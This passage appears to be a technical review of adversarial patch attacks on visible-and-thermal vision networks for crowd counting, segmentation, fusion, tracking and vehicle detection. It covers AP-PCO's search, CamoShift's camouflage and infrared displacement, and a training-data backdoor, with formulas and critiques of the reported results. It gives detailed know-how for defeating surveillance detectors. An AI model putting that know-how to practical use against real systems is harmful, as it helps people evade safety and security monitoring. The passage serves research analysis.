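The sum runs over the pixels under the patch. ∂J/∂X is how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which depends on the patch's position, and δX is how much the patch changes that pixel, which depends on the patch's colours. Suppose brightening the image by one unit raises J by 2 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another. A patch that brightens by 10 units works best at the first position, where it raises J by 20, but one that darkens by 10 units raises J by 30 at the second. An attacker who chose the bright patch before choosing a position would miss this better combination.

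The formula illustrates the argument but does not prove it, because it holds only for small changes and a patch replaces pixels outright. Li and colleagues also report that the joint search did more damage than optimising only the position and using random colours.

### One generation of differential evolution

AP-PCO searches for a patch with differential evolution, the method Wei, Huang and colleagues used for their aerogel outlines. It keeps a population of candidate patches, each written as a list of numbers V. In every generation, each candidate goes through three steps.

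*Mutation* picks three other candidates at random and combines them:

V_mut = V₁ + f · (V₂ − V₃)

The factor f controls the size of the step. *Crossover* then mixes this mutant with the original candidate. For each number in the list, the algorithm draws a random value between 0 and 1. It takes the mutant's number if the value is at most CR, the crossover probability, and keeps the original's otherwise. One randomly chosen number always comes from the mutant. Finally, *selection* tests the resulting trial patch on the network and keeps either the trial or the original, whichever scores higher.

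The following toy example uses invented numbers. The patch has only a horizontal position x and a brightness g, and the attacker wants to raise a crowd counter's error. Suppose that the error is

30 − |x − 270| / 10 − |g − 150| / 10

so the best patch is at position 270 with brightness 150. The attacker doesn't know this formula and sees only the error for each patch submitted. There are four candidates, f is 0.5 and CR is 0.7.

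For candidate A, at (100, 60), the algorithm randomly picks C as V₁, B as V₂ and D as V₃. The mutant's position is 260 + 0.5 × (200 − 180) = 270 and its brightness is 180 + 0.5 × (120 − 100) = 190. The random draws are 0.3 for position and 0.9 for brightness, so the trial takes the mutant's position but keeps A's brightness. The trial, (270, 60), raises the error from 4 to 21, so it replaces A. The table shows the whole generation.

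| Candidate | Original (x, g) | Error | Mutant | Trial | Error | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 60) | 4 | (270, 190) | (270, 60) | 21 | Trial |
| B | (200, 120) | 20 | (260, 160) | (260, 160) | 28 | Trial |
| C | (260, 180) | 26 | (240, 140) | (260, 140) | 28 | Trial |
| D | (180, 100) | 16 | (120, 60) | (120, 100) | 10 | Original |

The average error rises from 16.5 to 23.25 and the best from 26 to 28. No candidate can get worse, because failed trials are discarded. The steps also shrink as the search goes on, because the difference V₂ − V₃ is small once the candidates resemble each other. On crowd images, Li and colleagues show the candidates gathering where the crowd is densest.

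### The score and the number of queries

The score that decides between trial and original is

J = α · E + (1 − α) · S

E measures the damage to the network's output, S measures how inconspicuous the patch is, and α sets the balance between them. The main experiments use α = 1, which gives S no weight.

For segmentation, E depends on mIoU, which compares the network's labels with the correct ones. To compute E, the attacker therefore needs a correct label map for every attacked image, which is much more than access to the network's outputs. An attacker without these maps could substitute the network's own output on the clean image, and this might work nearly as well when the network is accurate. However, the published segmentation results come from a search that used the correct labels.

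The search also takes many queries. With a population of Q candidates, each image pair takes Q queries at the start and up to 200Q more over 200 generations. Li and colleagues don't report Q, f or CR, so readers can't calculate the actual number of queries from the paper. If Q were 30, as in the search for aerogel outlines, a test on 100 pairs could take about 600,000 queries.

A search stops early if the population's average score stays the same for ten generations. This happened for about 12 per cent of the crowd images, 60 per cent of the segmentation images and 21 per cent of the fusion images. Most searches on crowd images were still changing when they reached the limit, so a longer search might have found stronger patches. The segmentation searches that stopped early may have succeeded, or they may have reached a plateau where small changes no longer affected any labels.

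As with the shape attacks, each patch is made for one image pair. Li and colleagues don't test a patch on the next frame of a video or on a different network.

### Crowd counting

Li and colleagues drew 100 image pairs at random from each of three test sets: RGBT-CC, MF and, for image fusion, RoadScene. They attacked three networks per task, all with their published weights. As a control, they used patches with random positions and colours. The table gives the GAME(0) counting error.

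| Network | No patch | Random patch | AP-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BL+IADM | 13.70 | 14.20 | 40.55 |
| CAGNet | 11.15 | 11.41 | 21.05 |
| CFAFNet | 11.15 | 11.11 | 59.19 |

RGBT-CC images contain 68 people on average, so an error of 59 is close to the size of the whole crowd. CFAFNet is the most vulnerable of the three networks, although it was designed to tolerate misaligned image pairs. Random patches hardly affected any of the networks, so simply placing a small coloured disc somewhere in the picture does not explain the results.

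The control has the same weakness as the plain shapes in the aerogel test, because each random patch had only one attempt. The first generation consists entirely of random patches, so reporting the best of them would have required no extra queries and would have shown how much the evolution contributed.

On clean images, CFAFNet's GAME(0) is 42 per cent of its GAME(3), which is computed over 64 cells, so many local errors cancel out. Under attack, GAME(3) is 83.18 and GAME(0) is 71 per cent of it, so the new errors within an image mostly push the count in the same direction. The scores don't show where these errors occur, so they could be concentrated around the patch.

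Li and colleagues also argue that the damage is about equal on every image, because the standard deviation of BL+IADM's error barely changes, from 19.99 to 19.73. This doesn't follow. If two images have errors of 10 and 30 before an attack and 60 and 40 after it, the standard deviation stays at 10, but one error grew by 50 and the other by 10.

The other two networks don't show the same stability either. Li and colleagues also report the root mean square error, which together with GAME(0) gives the standard deviation of each network's errors. CAGNet's rises from 13.7 to 20.2 and CFAFNet's from 13.0 to 22.1, so the errors vary more across images. The average increases are still far too large to be chance, since a standard deviation of about 20 over 100 images gives a standard error of about 2.

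### Position, size and colours

Further tests on BL+IADM help separate the effects of placement and colour. A single-colour disc with a radius of 40 pixels, whose colour and position the search had chosen, raised GAME(0) to 25.81. This increase over clean images was 45 per cent of the full attack's. Some of it probably comes from hiding people, since the search moves the patch to the densest part of the crowd.

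Adding a second colour made no difference to the error, which was 25.23. Five colours raised it to 28.83 and ten to 39.59. The main experiment, which also used ten colours and the same radius, gave 40.55. Li and colleagues didn't try more than ten colours, so the error might have kept rising.

The test of patch size used one colour throughout.

| Radius (pixels) | Share of a 640-by-480 image | GAME(0) |
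|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 13.70 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 20.35 |
| 40 | 1.6% | 25.81 |
| 80 | 6.5% | 34.15 |

Each doubling of the patch's radius quadruples its area but less than doubles the increase in error. A ten-colour patch with a radius of 40 increases the error more than the single-colour patch with a radius of 80, which has four times the area. So for this network, the choice of colours matters more than the area covered.

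The number of colours affected the other tasks differently. In segmentation, Li and colleagues tested it only on OpenRess, where one colour gave an mIoU of 6.65 and ten gave 6.69. For the fusion network Res2Fusion, one or two colours did slightly more damage than five or ten. With more colours, the search must optimise more numbers in the same 200 generations, which may explain why the extra colours didn't help.

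### Segmentation

AP-PCO's segmentation results range from near-total failure of the network to almost no difference from a random patch. The table gives mIoU.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | AP-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEANet | 52.52 | 50.32 | 1.58 |
| SGFNet | 53.40 | 52.58 | 39.62 |
| OpenRess | 24.41 | 6.99 | 6.69 |

The FEANet result is the best evidence that a small patch can disrupt an entire output map. The MF dataset has eight object classes plus background, and background fills most of each picture. FEANet's average IoU over these nine classes was 1.58 per cent, so even if every object class had an IoU of zero, the background's IoU would be only about 14 per cent. FEANet must therefore have mislabelled most of the background, far beyond the patch.

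Attention may explain how the disturbance spread. FEANet uses attention to strengthen some features and weaken others, so a patch that upsets these weights could affect distant parts of the image. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation or examine why the patch affected SGFNet so much less. SGFNet lost about 14 points, compared with 0.8 for the random patch, but kept almost three quarters of its original score.

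On OpenRess, the segmentation network from the earlier comparison of single-image attacks, a random patch did nearly as much damage as AP-PCO, so we can learn almost nothing about AP-PCO from that result. OpenRess also scored less than half as high as the other networks on clean images. Judging by PSNR, its random patches caused squared pixel differences more than three times as large as the other networks' random patches did in infrared images, and nearly twice as large in visible images. OpenRess may be extremely fragile, or its images or patches may have been prepared incorrectly for the test.

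None of these attacks lets the attacker choose which object the network gets wrong. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes one that does, but it requires tampering with the training data. The attacker adds a pattern to one object in some training images and changes that object's label, for example from "car" to "bump". The trained network then mislabels a car that carries the pattern but should label other cars correctly.

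This pattern also comes in two versions, a colour texture for the visible image and a black-and-white checkerboard for the thermal one. The checkerboard is kept simple so that it is easier to produce on a real object. A backdoor of this kind tests whether someone could corrupt a network during training, whereas AP-PCO tests the weaknesses of a network that nobody has tampered with.

### Image fusion

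The image-fusion scores barely moved. Li and colleagues used five measures of quality, including PSNR and the correlation between the fused image and its inputs. (PSNR here measures the quality of the fused picture, not how well the patch is hidden.)

| Network | PSNR, no patch | PSNR, random | PSNR, AP-PCO | Correlation, no patch | Correlation, random | Correlation, AP-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
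| UNFusion | 13.89 | 13.88 | 13.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Res2Fusion | 15.84 | 15.74 | 15.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| MaeFuse | 15.81 | 15.81 | 15.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The optimised patches did slightly more damage than random ones, but even the largest change was small. A measure of how well fusion preserves edges fell by at most 0.02, and on MaeFuse it was unchanged to two decimal places.

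The damage may not have spread beyond the patch. Res2Fusion's PSNR fell by 0.84 dB, which corresponds to an increase of about 360 in the mean squared difference on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The disc used against fusion has a radius of 30 pixels and covers just under 1 per cent of a 640-by-480 image, but it could add up to about 600 by itself. A network that merely copied a high-contrast disc into the fused image could therefore produce the whole drop in PSNR.

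Scores averaged over the whole image may also fail to reflect what matters to a user. If the disc hid a pedestrian in the fused image, the scores would hardly change, but a detector applied to that image would miss the person. Running a detector on the fused images would have been a more useful test.

Li and colleagues claim "consistently strong attack performance across multiple architectures". This holds for crowd counting, where all three networks did much worse with these patches than with random ones, although CAGNet's error grew far less than CFAFNet's. In segmentation, it holds for FEANet and, to a lesser extent, SGFNet. It doesn't hold for the other four of the nine networks tested, which are OpenRess and all the fusion networks.

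### The corridor test

Li and colleagues also tested physical patches in a laboratory corridor. They give no scores, only example outputs for all three tasks, in which the patches appear to work. These examples show that a patch can disturb a network in at least some views, but not how often this happens or whether a plain disc in the same place would work as well.

The infrared part of the test is particularly hard to interpret. AP-PCO calculates the patch's infrared grey levels from its printed colours by a fixed rule, without measuring any material. Indoors, there is no sunlight to heat the colours unevenly, so an ordinary print couldn't reproduce the infrared pattern that the search optimised.

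Even the visible pattern would change with distance, because the colours in the digital patch alternate from one pixel to the next and a camera further away would blend them. The patch might then act more like the single-colour version, which had less than half the effect on crowd counting.

The patch's position would also be hard to reproduce in a real scene. The search can put the disc almost anywhere in an image, including in front of the densest part of a crowd. A physical disc would need something to hold it there, and the people would have moved by the time the search finished. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes in viewing angle and lighting may weaken the attack, and they leave a systematic study to future work.

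### Patches against trackers

Like a detector, a tracker outputs a box, but it has a different weakness. It receives the target's position in the first frame, stores that part of the image as a template and searches later frames for the best match. An attacker can succeed by pulling the match away from the target, even if the tracker still reports a box with high confidence.

In *Cross-Modal Stealth* (2025), Xiang, Yan and colleagues presented what they describe as the first attack on trackers that combine visible and thermal images. Their attack is white-box, and they train a patch generator against each tracker. The visible patch comes from an image generator that can produce realistic pictures of cats, and a second network refines it. For the thermal image, another network chooses the outline of a plain black shape.

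One of the training losses is

L_center = −‖C(predicted) − C(true)‖²

where C is the centre of a box. If the predicted box is 30 pixels to the right of the target and 40 pixels below it, the distance is 50 and the loss is −2,500. Lowering the loss pushes the box further away. Two more losses move the points where the tracker finds the best match, first in the images and then in the tracker's combined response to both.

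Xiang and colleagues trained their patches on the RGBT234 dataset and tested them on both RGBT234 and LasHeR, which was not used in training. The table gives the precision rate, the percentage of frames in which the predicted centre is close to the true one.

| Tracker | RGBT234, no patch | Random noise | Optimised patch | LasHeR, no patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
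| ViPT | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 31.0 |
| BAT | 86.8 | 84.5 | 60.9 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 37.1 |
| APFNet | 82.7 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| MANet | 77.7 | 69.7 | 34.9 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 38.9 |

Unlike in AP-PCO, one patch design has to work across many videos. Against ViPT and BAT, the patch lowered precision more on the new dataset than on the training data. Against MANet, the drop shrank from 42.8 points on the training data to 6.6 on the new dataset, so the patch didn't always generalise.

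A patch of random noise improved APFNet's tracking on RGBT234 by 5.7 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a constant noisy square gives the tracker a reliable landmark, especially if the tracker updates itself during the video, as APFNet and MANet do. The attack could fail for a similar reason if a person already wore the patch when tracking began, because the template would then include the patch and the tracker might follow it. The digital tests don't cover this case, since the patch appears only from the second frame.

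In a physical test with the tracker ViPT, precision fell from 99.8 to 70.9 per cent, so the tracker still stayed close to the target in about seven frames out of ten. The researchers did not report a result for a random patch for comparison. To handle changing angles, they followed four points on the target from frame to frame and warped the patch to match during training, which worked better than random transformations.

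*ACAttack* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a second attack from the same team, gives the visible and infrared patches the same outline, which makes them easier to line up on a real target. During optimisation, it alternately weakens whichever image contributes more of the information the two share. This fits the crowd-counting result, in which disturbing the infrared image alone caused most of the damage. A tracker that can shift its reliance between the images is harder to attack than one with a fixed preference, and another of the attack's losses tries to disrupt this shifting directly.

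Some of the research so far on defending these trackers has dealt with perturbations far fainter than a patch. In *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues report near-normal tracking under perturbations of up to 4/255 of the pixel range.

*Patch-based Adversarial Example Generation Method for Multi-spectral Object Tracking* takes a similar approach to patch design, with a generated texture for visible images and an optimised outline for infrared ones. It tests the attack on SiamRPN, which predicts boxes, and SiamMask, which also predicts the target's outline. The attack succeeds on a video if the tracker follows the target correctly without the patch but loses it with the patch. Against SiamRPN in daytime, it succeeded on 31 of 38 visible videos and 30 of 42 infrared ones. It was less effective against SiamMask in visible light, succeeding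 on 22 of 41 daytime videos.

The infrared attack worked much better than HOTCOLD, which defeated SiamRPN in 10 of the same 42 daytime videos. The visible and infrared results come from separate tests, so they don't show how often the two patches would defeat a tracker that uses both images.

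## Limiting the patch's colours so that it stands out less in infrared, 2026

AP-PCO's black-box search picks colours for a disc that appears in both images. Vivid colours work well in the visible image because they break up textures and edges. Infrared images are grey and their brightness mostly changes gradually, so the same colours leave an obvious artefact there. If the file stores infrared brightness as three equal channels, an orange disc would be the only coloured object in the image.

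Li and colleagues address this with a rule that derives the infrared patch from the visible one and tones it down. Shao's single-camera attack in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) had already limited a patch's brightness to make it less conspicuous to people. The paper reported that patches have "strong redundancy to brightness", meaning they can lose much of it and still work.

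### One list of colours, two images

In the visible image, AP-PCO multiplies the colours into the disc through the mask, which produces a bright region. For the infrared image, it converts the same colours to grey, compresses their intensity and superimposes them on the background. Li and colleagues give no formula for these steps and don't report the grey weights or the compression factor.

An example with assumed values shows what the rule might do. In the visible image, an orange with RGB values of (220, 130, 70) replaces whatever was there, such as grey pavement at (80, 85, 90). The common grey formula from the red-and-green check example converts the orange to 150, and an illustrative compression factor of 0.4 reduces that to 60.

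The result then depends on whether "superimposing" means blending the compressed grey with 60 per cent of the background or pasting it in unblended. The table gives the infrared value for a cool and a warm background, with the difference from the background in brackets.

| Background | Grey pasted without compression | Compressed and blended | Compressed and pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (cool) | 150 (+60) | 114 (+24) | 60 (−30) |
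| 200 (warm) | 150 (−50) | 180 (−20) | 60 (−140) |

Blending shrinks every difference to 40 per cent of its original size, which cuts the squared error about sixfold. Pasting also helps against the cool background, but against the warm one it makes the disc far more conspicuous than it would be without compression. On crowd images, the search tends to put the disc in front of the densest group of people, who are usually warm. Anyone reproducing the method would therefore need to know whether Li and colleagues used blending or pasting.

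Reusing the colours keeps the search to 33 parameters, while a separate list of ten infrared greys would raise the number to 43. However, reusing them means the attacker can no longer choose the infrared pattern independently.

### What the rule costs on SGFNet

Li and colleagues tested the rule by running the attack with and without it on a segmentation network. They don't name the network beside the results, but the figures with the rule match those for SGFNet. SGFNet was a good choice because random patches hardly affect it, so the attack's success there depends on the patch's design. Recall is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes.

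| | No patch | Patch without the rule | Patch with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 53.40 | 36.06 | 39.62 |
| Recall | 66.47 | 42.86 | 56.78 |
| Infrared PSNR (dB) | – | 26.26 | 33.35 |
| Infrared SSIM | – | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Visible PSNR (dB) | – | 20.44 | 20.72 |

The rule raises infrared PSNR by 7.1 dB, which corresponds to a fall in the mean squared difference from about 154 to 30 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The visible image hardly changes.

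Limiting the colours also weakens the attack. The patch lowers mIoU by 17.3 points without the colour limit and by 13.8 with it, about a fifth less. The drop in recall shrinks much more, from 23.6 points to 9.7, a reduction of 59 per cent. Li and colleagues write that attack effectiveness "decreases slightly", which is wrong for recall and generous even for mIoU.

The two scores probably differ because the search tries to lower only mIoU, which counts both the pixels of an object that the network misses and the pixels it wrongly adds. Recall counts only the missed ones. With the rule, the network seems to find many more of the objects' pixels but also to put wrong labels on more of their surroundings. An attacker who wanted objects to disappear from the label map would therefore lose more than half of the effect. (This assumes that the reported recall is ordinary recall. The formula in the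 paper divides by the pixels the network assigned to a class, which would make it precision, but this is presumably a slip.)

The evidence comes from one network and 100 image pairs. Li and colleagues report no equivalent test for crowd counting, where disturbing the infrared image caused most of the damage, so making the patch stand out less in infrared might weaken the attack more.

### Rewarding a less visible patch

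The score that guides AP-PCO's search, J = αE + (1 − α)S, offers another way to make the patch less conspicuous. E is the damage and S is the measure of inconspicuousness, which for crowd counting and segmentation is

S = PSNR_vis + PSNR_inf + 20 · (SSIM_vis + SSIM_inf)

In S, one decibel of PSNR in either image counts as much as 0.05 of SSIM. SSIM changed by less than 0.01 across the crowd-counting tests of α, so in those tests S in practice measures PSNR. Image fusion has no S because Li and colleagues already use PSNR and SSIM to measure the attack's success.

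The weight α sets how much damage counts relative to PSNR in the search. At α = 0.5, one decibel of PSNR counts as much as one miscounted person or one point of mIoU. At α = 0.1, one decibel counts as much as nine miscounted people or nine points of mIoU.

The main experiments use α = 1, so the search gives no weight to hiding the patch, and only the colour rule limits how much it stands out. Within that limit, optimised patches stood out more in infrared than random ones on every counting and segmentation network except OpenRess. On those five networks, they had a lower infrared PSNR, with 1.8 to 2.8 times the squared error.

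Li and colleagues tried three values of α on the crowd counter BL+IADM and on OpenRess. PSNR is in decibels.

| α | BL+IADM: GAME(0) | Visible PSNR | Infrared PSNR | OpenRess: mIoU | Visible PSNR | Infrared PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.58 | 25.29 | 28.15 | 6.69 | 20.05 | 31.88 |
| 0.5 | 39.21 | 26.45 | 28.85 | 6.88 | 24.79 | 59.06 |
| 0.1 | 30.88 | 32.85 | 33.64 | 6.88 | 24.80 | 59.29 |

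With the crowd counter, there is a trade-off between making the patch stand out less and keeping the attack effective. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the counting error by only 0.37, which is less than the gap of about one person between this α = 1 result and the main experiment's 40.55 with the same stated settings. Lowering α to 0.1 cuts the squared error almost sixfold in the visible image and by a factor of 3.5 in infrared, but the attack loses a third of its effect.

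On OpenRess, infrared PSNR rises to 59 dB at α = 0.5, making the patch almost invisible in infrared, while mIoU rises by only 0.19. The attack loses little strength because nearly any patch breaks this network, even a random one. E is therefore about the same for every candidate, and the search can pick the one with the best S. This also explains why α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 give almost identical results, since the weight on E hardly matters if E doesn't vary.

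The optimised patch had an advantage of only 0.30 points over a random one on OpenRess, and setting α to 0.5 reduced that advantage by 0.19 points. These differences are too small to mean much, and they are no evidence that the patch can be made less conspicuous without making it less effective.

At 59 dB, the infrared image is practically unchanged, so the attack has become visible-only. This is possible on OpenRess because the visible-only attack worked almost as well as the joint one in the earlier comparison. It isn't possible on BL+IADM, which may be why infrared PSNR stayed below 34 dB there even when the search weighted PSNR so heavily. SGFNet would have been the most useful network for this test, because it could have shown whether a lower α or the colour rule reduces the damage less at the same infrared PSNR.

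### What whole-image scores conceal

PSNR and SSIM are averages over the whole image, so the 98.4 per cent that the disc leaves untouched keeps them high.

If all the error lies inside the disc, a PSNR of 26.26 dB corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 97 grey levels there, 33.35 dB to about 43, and 59 dB to about 2. The colour rule therefore more than halves the patch's infrared contrast on SGFNet, but a difference of 43 levels out of 255 would still normally be easy to see against a smooth background.

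A small, glaring patch can also have the same PSNR as a large, faint one. For example, a disc with a radius of 20 pixels that differs from the background by 100 grey levels scores the same as one with a radius of 40 pixels that differs by 50. Doubling the radius at constant contrast lowers PSNR by 6 dB. In Li and colleagues' test of patch size, infrared PSNR fell from 31.17 to 25.39 and then to 20.26 dB as the radius doubled twice, so most of the drop was due to the patch's larger area.

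SSIM is even harder to interpret. Software usually calculates it in small windows, often 11 pixels wide, and averages the results. Windows of that size centred on or near the disc make up about 2 per cent of the image. If they all scored zero, meaning no structural similarity, the image would still score 0.98. The infrared SSIM of 0.980 without the colour rule is therefore close to the worst result that a patch of this size would normally produce. The small rise to 0.984 with the rule corresponds to an increase in the average score inside those windows from nearly zero to about 0.2.

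The visible SSIM for segmentation is a poor guide to how visible the patch is. It is about 0.85 for SGFNet, with or without the rule, and 0.86 for random patches. A disc of this size could only reduce the average to about 0.96, even if every affected window had the lowest possible score of −1. The visible images must therefore have changed outside the disc as well, perhaps through resizing or compression. Li and colleagues don't explain the low values.

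### What people notice

Asking people is the best check on these scores. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected over 30,000 judgements, mainly from computer science students, on images altered by 20 attacks. One attack added a small black-and-white square that changed 1.5 per cent of an image's pixels on average, almost the same share as AP-PCO's disc, and its SSIM was 0.953. But participants noticed patch attacks, the group that includes this square, 92.7 per cent of the time when they saw the original alongside, and 89.0 per cent of the time when they saw only other clean images for comparison.

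These participants were looking for tampering, which an operator watching a screen usually isn't. The patches were also backdoor triggers, mostly on very small images, and small patches were harder to spot in larger ones. More generally, PSNR and SSIM predicted people's judgements well for faint noise spread over the whole image but only weakly for patches. So researchers can use these scores to compare two levels of noise, but have much less reason to trust them for a disc-shaped patch.

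In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 126 people to rate the naturalness of 2,688 driving-simulator images of cars, some with adversarial patterns, from 1 to 5. Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. The image-similarity measures SSIM and PSNR had rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.36 with these ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On 504 real photographs, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.32.

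They advise against using SSIM to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, although it was the best of the existing measures they tried. Their own network, trained on the ratings, reached a correlation of 0.75 on simulated images but only 0.43 on the photographs. Part of the difficulty is that a score based on one view can't account for how natural the same pattern looks from another angle or in different light. Changing these conditions improved ratings by up to 35 per cent.

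A comparison between two other papers suggests that scoring only the patched region doesn't solve the problem. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), which introduced AdvCam, 130 people judged images with an ordinary adversarial patch natural 19.0 per cent of the time and images with the camouflaged version 80.7 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues scored just the patched region and gave AdvCam an SSIM of 0.948 and DPatch, an undisguised patch, 0.930. On LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts, DPatch came out closer to the original than AdvCam. The large gap in human judgements almost disappeared in SSIM and reversed in LPIPS, but the comparison is only suggestive because the papers used different patches and images.

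The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that user studies will likely remain necessary despite their subjectivity, because conventional scores don't capture how people perceive a patch.

All of these studies used visible images, so they can't show how noticeable a toned-down disc is in infrared. Li and colleagues report no direct test of this, such as having people look for the disc in infrared images with and without the colour rule.

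The rule can hide the disc only from someone watching the infrared feed or from software that checks it. Passers-by don't see thermal infrared, and the visible disc stays as bright as before. An operator with both feeds on screen would probably notice the visible disc whatever the infrared image showed, at least in daylight.

### From a grey-level rule to a real surface

The colour rule takes no account of temperature or emissivity, which would determine the infrared values of a printed disc.

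In sunlight, the rule gets the order of the colours wrong. It converts colours to grey and compresses the result, which leaves white brightest and black darkest. But sunlit black ink becomes warmer than white, so it looks brighter in infrared. A printed black-and-white patch in the sun would therefore show roughly the negative of the pattern that AP-PCO had optimised, whereas an error in the compression factor would change only the pattern's strength.

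An attacker could instead look for materials with the right colour and emissivity. But AP-PCO's search chooses from all RGB colours, not just those of real materials as in the search by Huang and colleagues, so there may be no material for some of the pairs of colour and grey level it needs.

Indoors, the printed pattern would almost disappear in infrared even without limits on its colours. Toning down the colours would not hide the disc itself, which would show up as a plain, cool circle when held in front of a warm crowd.

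## Camouflage and a displaced infrared target, September 2026

Limiting AP-PCO's colours made its disc fainter in infrared but left it bright in the visible image. CamoShift, which Zhu and colleagues presented in September 2026, disguises the visible patch as part of the object that carries it. It also moves the target in the infrared image, so the target's position differs between the two images.

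These features respond to two criticisms of earlier two-camera attacks. Zhu and colleagues argue that those attacks needed extreme colour contrasts, such as black beside white, to create enough difference in infrared, and that people notice such patterns immediately. The attacks also left the target in the same place in both images. A fused detector combines visible and infrared features from matching locations, so a car's features in the two images still lined up even when the attack badly disfigured it.

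### Disguising the patch

The camouflage module takes a crop of the vehicle from the visible image and a picture of a texture such as rust, dried mud or a stain.

A style loss compares the patch with the texture. Both pass through VGG, an image-recognition network, and the loss compares which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. Two photographs of rust therefore match even if the rusty spots are in different places. A content loss compares the patch with the vehicle at each position, which preserves local structure such as panel edges.

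A colour loss adds up the differences between patch and vehicle in the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. If one channel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15 on the vehicle, but 160 and 40 on the patch, that channel adds 40 + 25 = 65. A patch that is half black and half white has a standard deviation of about 128 in every channel, so this loss penalises the contrast that earlier patches used.

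Further terms penalise roughness, low SSIM and high LPIPS. The attack loss opposes these penalties. For each remaining prediction around the target, it multiplies the detector's confidence that an object is present by the probability of the correct class, and the optimiser lowers the average. An RGB-to-infrared adapter produces the patch's infrared version, so the same printed colours have to work in both images.

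### Moving the infrared target

In a feature map with a stride of 16, neighbouring cells are 16 image pixels apart, so a target that moves by 3 pixels usually stays in the same cell. The displacement module is designed to move the infrared target into a different cell.

It assigns each target to a feature map with a stride s of 8, 16 or 32 pixels, depending on the target's size. A small network then reads the target's features and outputs one number for each axis, g_x and g_y. The horizontal offset is

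Δx = 1.5 · s · tanh(g_x)

and the vertical offset has the same form. The tanh function always gives a value between −1 and 1, so at stride 16 the target can move at most 1.5 × 16 = 24 pixels along each axis, or one and a half cells. If tanh gives 0.5 horizontally and −0.25 vertically, the target moves 12 pixels one way and 6 the other. The limits at strides 8 and 32 are 12 and 48 pixels. A penalty on the offset, measured in strides, favours small shifts.

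Moving the infrared target would leave a hole, so the module first erases it with LaMa, a network that fills gaps in images with plausible background. It then pastes the target back at the new position with softened edges, while the target in the visible image stays where it was. For example, suppose a row of infrared pixels has the values 40, 40, 200, 200, 40, 40, where the 200s are the warm target. Erasing the target gives 40 throughout, and pasting it back one pixel to the right gives 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 40.

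The module's attack loss lowers the detector's confidence at both the old and new positions, reduces the similarity between visible and infrared features at the old position, and flattens the fused features across both positions. For example, flattening fused responses of 9, 1, 1 and 1 to 3, 3, 3 and 3 keeps the same average but removes the peak that marks a target.

### Balancing attack and disguise

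A strong attack tends to spoil the disguise, and the reverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during optimisation:

loss = (1 + β_att) · L_att + λ · (1 + β_cost) · L_cost

β_att = exp(−L_cost / T_cost) and β_cost = exp(−L_att / T_att)

L_att combines the attack losses, and L_cost combines the penalties on the patch's appearance and the size of the offset. The two T values set how quickly the weights change. The table shows two invented cases with λ and both T values set to 1.

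| | L_att | L_cost | Weight on attack | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack, poor disguise | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Weak attack, good disguise | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.22 |

The optimiser treats β_att and β_cost as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise it could shrink the weight on the attack loss by making the patch uglier, which might lower the total loss without improving the attack.

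### When a displaced target counts as missed

An ordinary attack success rate counts a target as missed if the detector outputs no box at its original position. This overstates the success of an attack that shifts the target's position in infrared, because the detector may still report the vehicle at the new position.

Suppose a car is 64 pixels square and its infrared image moves 24 pixels to the right. A detector that follows the infrared image outputs a box whose IoU with the original position is 40/88, or 0.45. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the car counts as missed even though the detector found it.

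Zhu and colleagues address this with *Strict-ASR*, which counts an attack as successful only if no box matches either the original or the shifted position. On DroneVehicle with YOLOv8, CamoShift's ordinary success rate is 93.7 per cent and its Strict-ASR is 78.4 per cent, so in about a sixth of the apparent successes the detector had reported the vehicle at its shifted infrared position. The two rates are the same for attacks that don't move the target.

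There are good reasons for a fused detector to rely on the infrared image. *COMO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the detector that is CamoShift's main target, used the infrared boxes in DroneVehicle as ground truth for both training and testing. With YOLOv8 as the base, infrared images alone also gave a higher mAP50 than visible images alone (81.6 against 72.6 per cent).

The paper reports no strict version of mAP50. If the reference boxes stay at the original position, a box on the displaced vehicle counts as a false alarm and lowers mAP50. This may explain why mAP50 on COMO is 21.81 under CamoShift but 54.01 under the adapted HOTCOLD attack, although their Strict-ASRs are similar, at 64.23 and 62.70 per cent.

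### What each part contributes

The ablation used DroneVehicle and COMO. Each row adds one part to the row above.

| Version | Strict-ASR (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patch | 32.3 | 0.972 |
| With the infrared adapter | 53.1 | 0.892 |
| With camouflage | 44.2 | 0.937 |
| With displacement | 60.2 | 0.923 |
| With the balancing loss | 64.2 | 0.975 |

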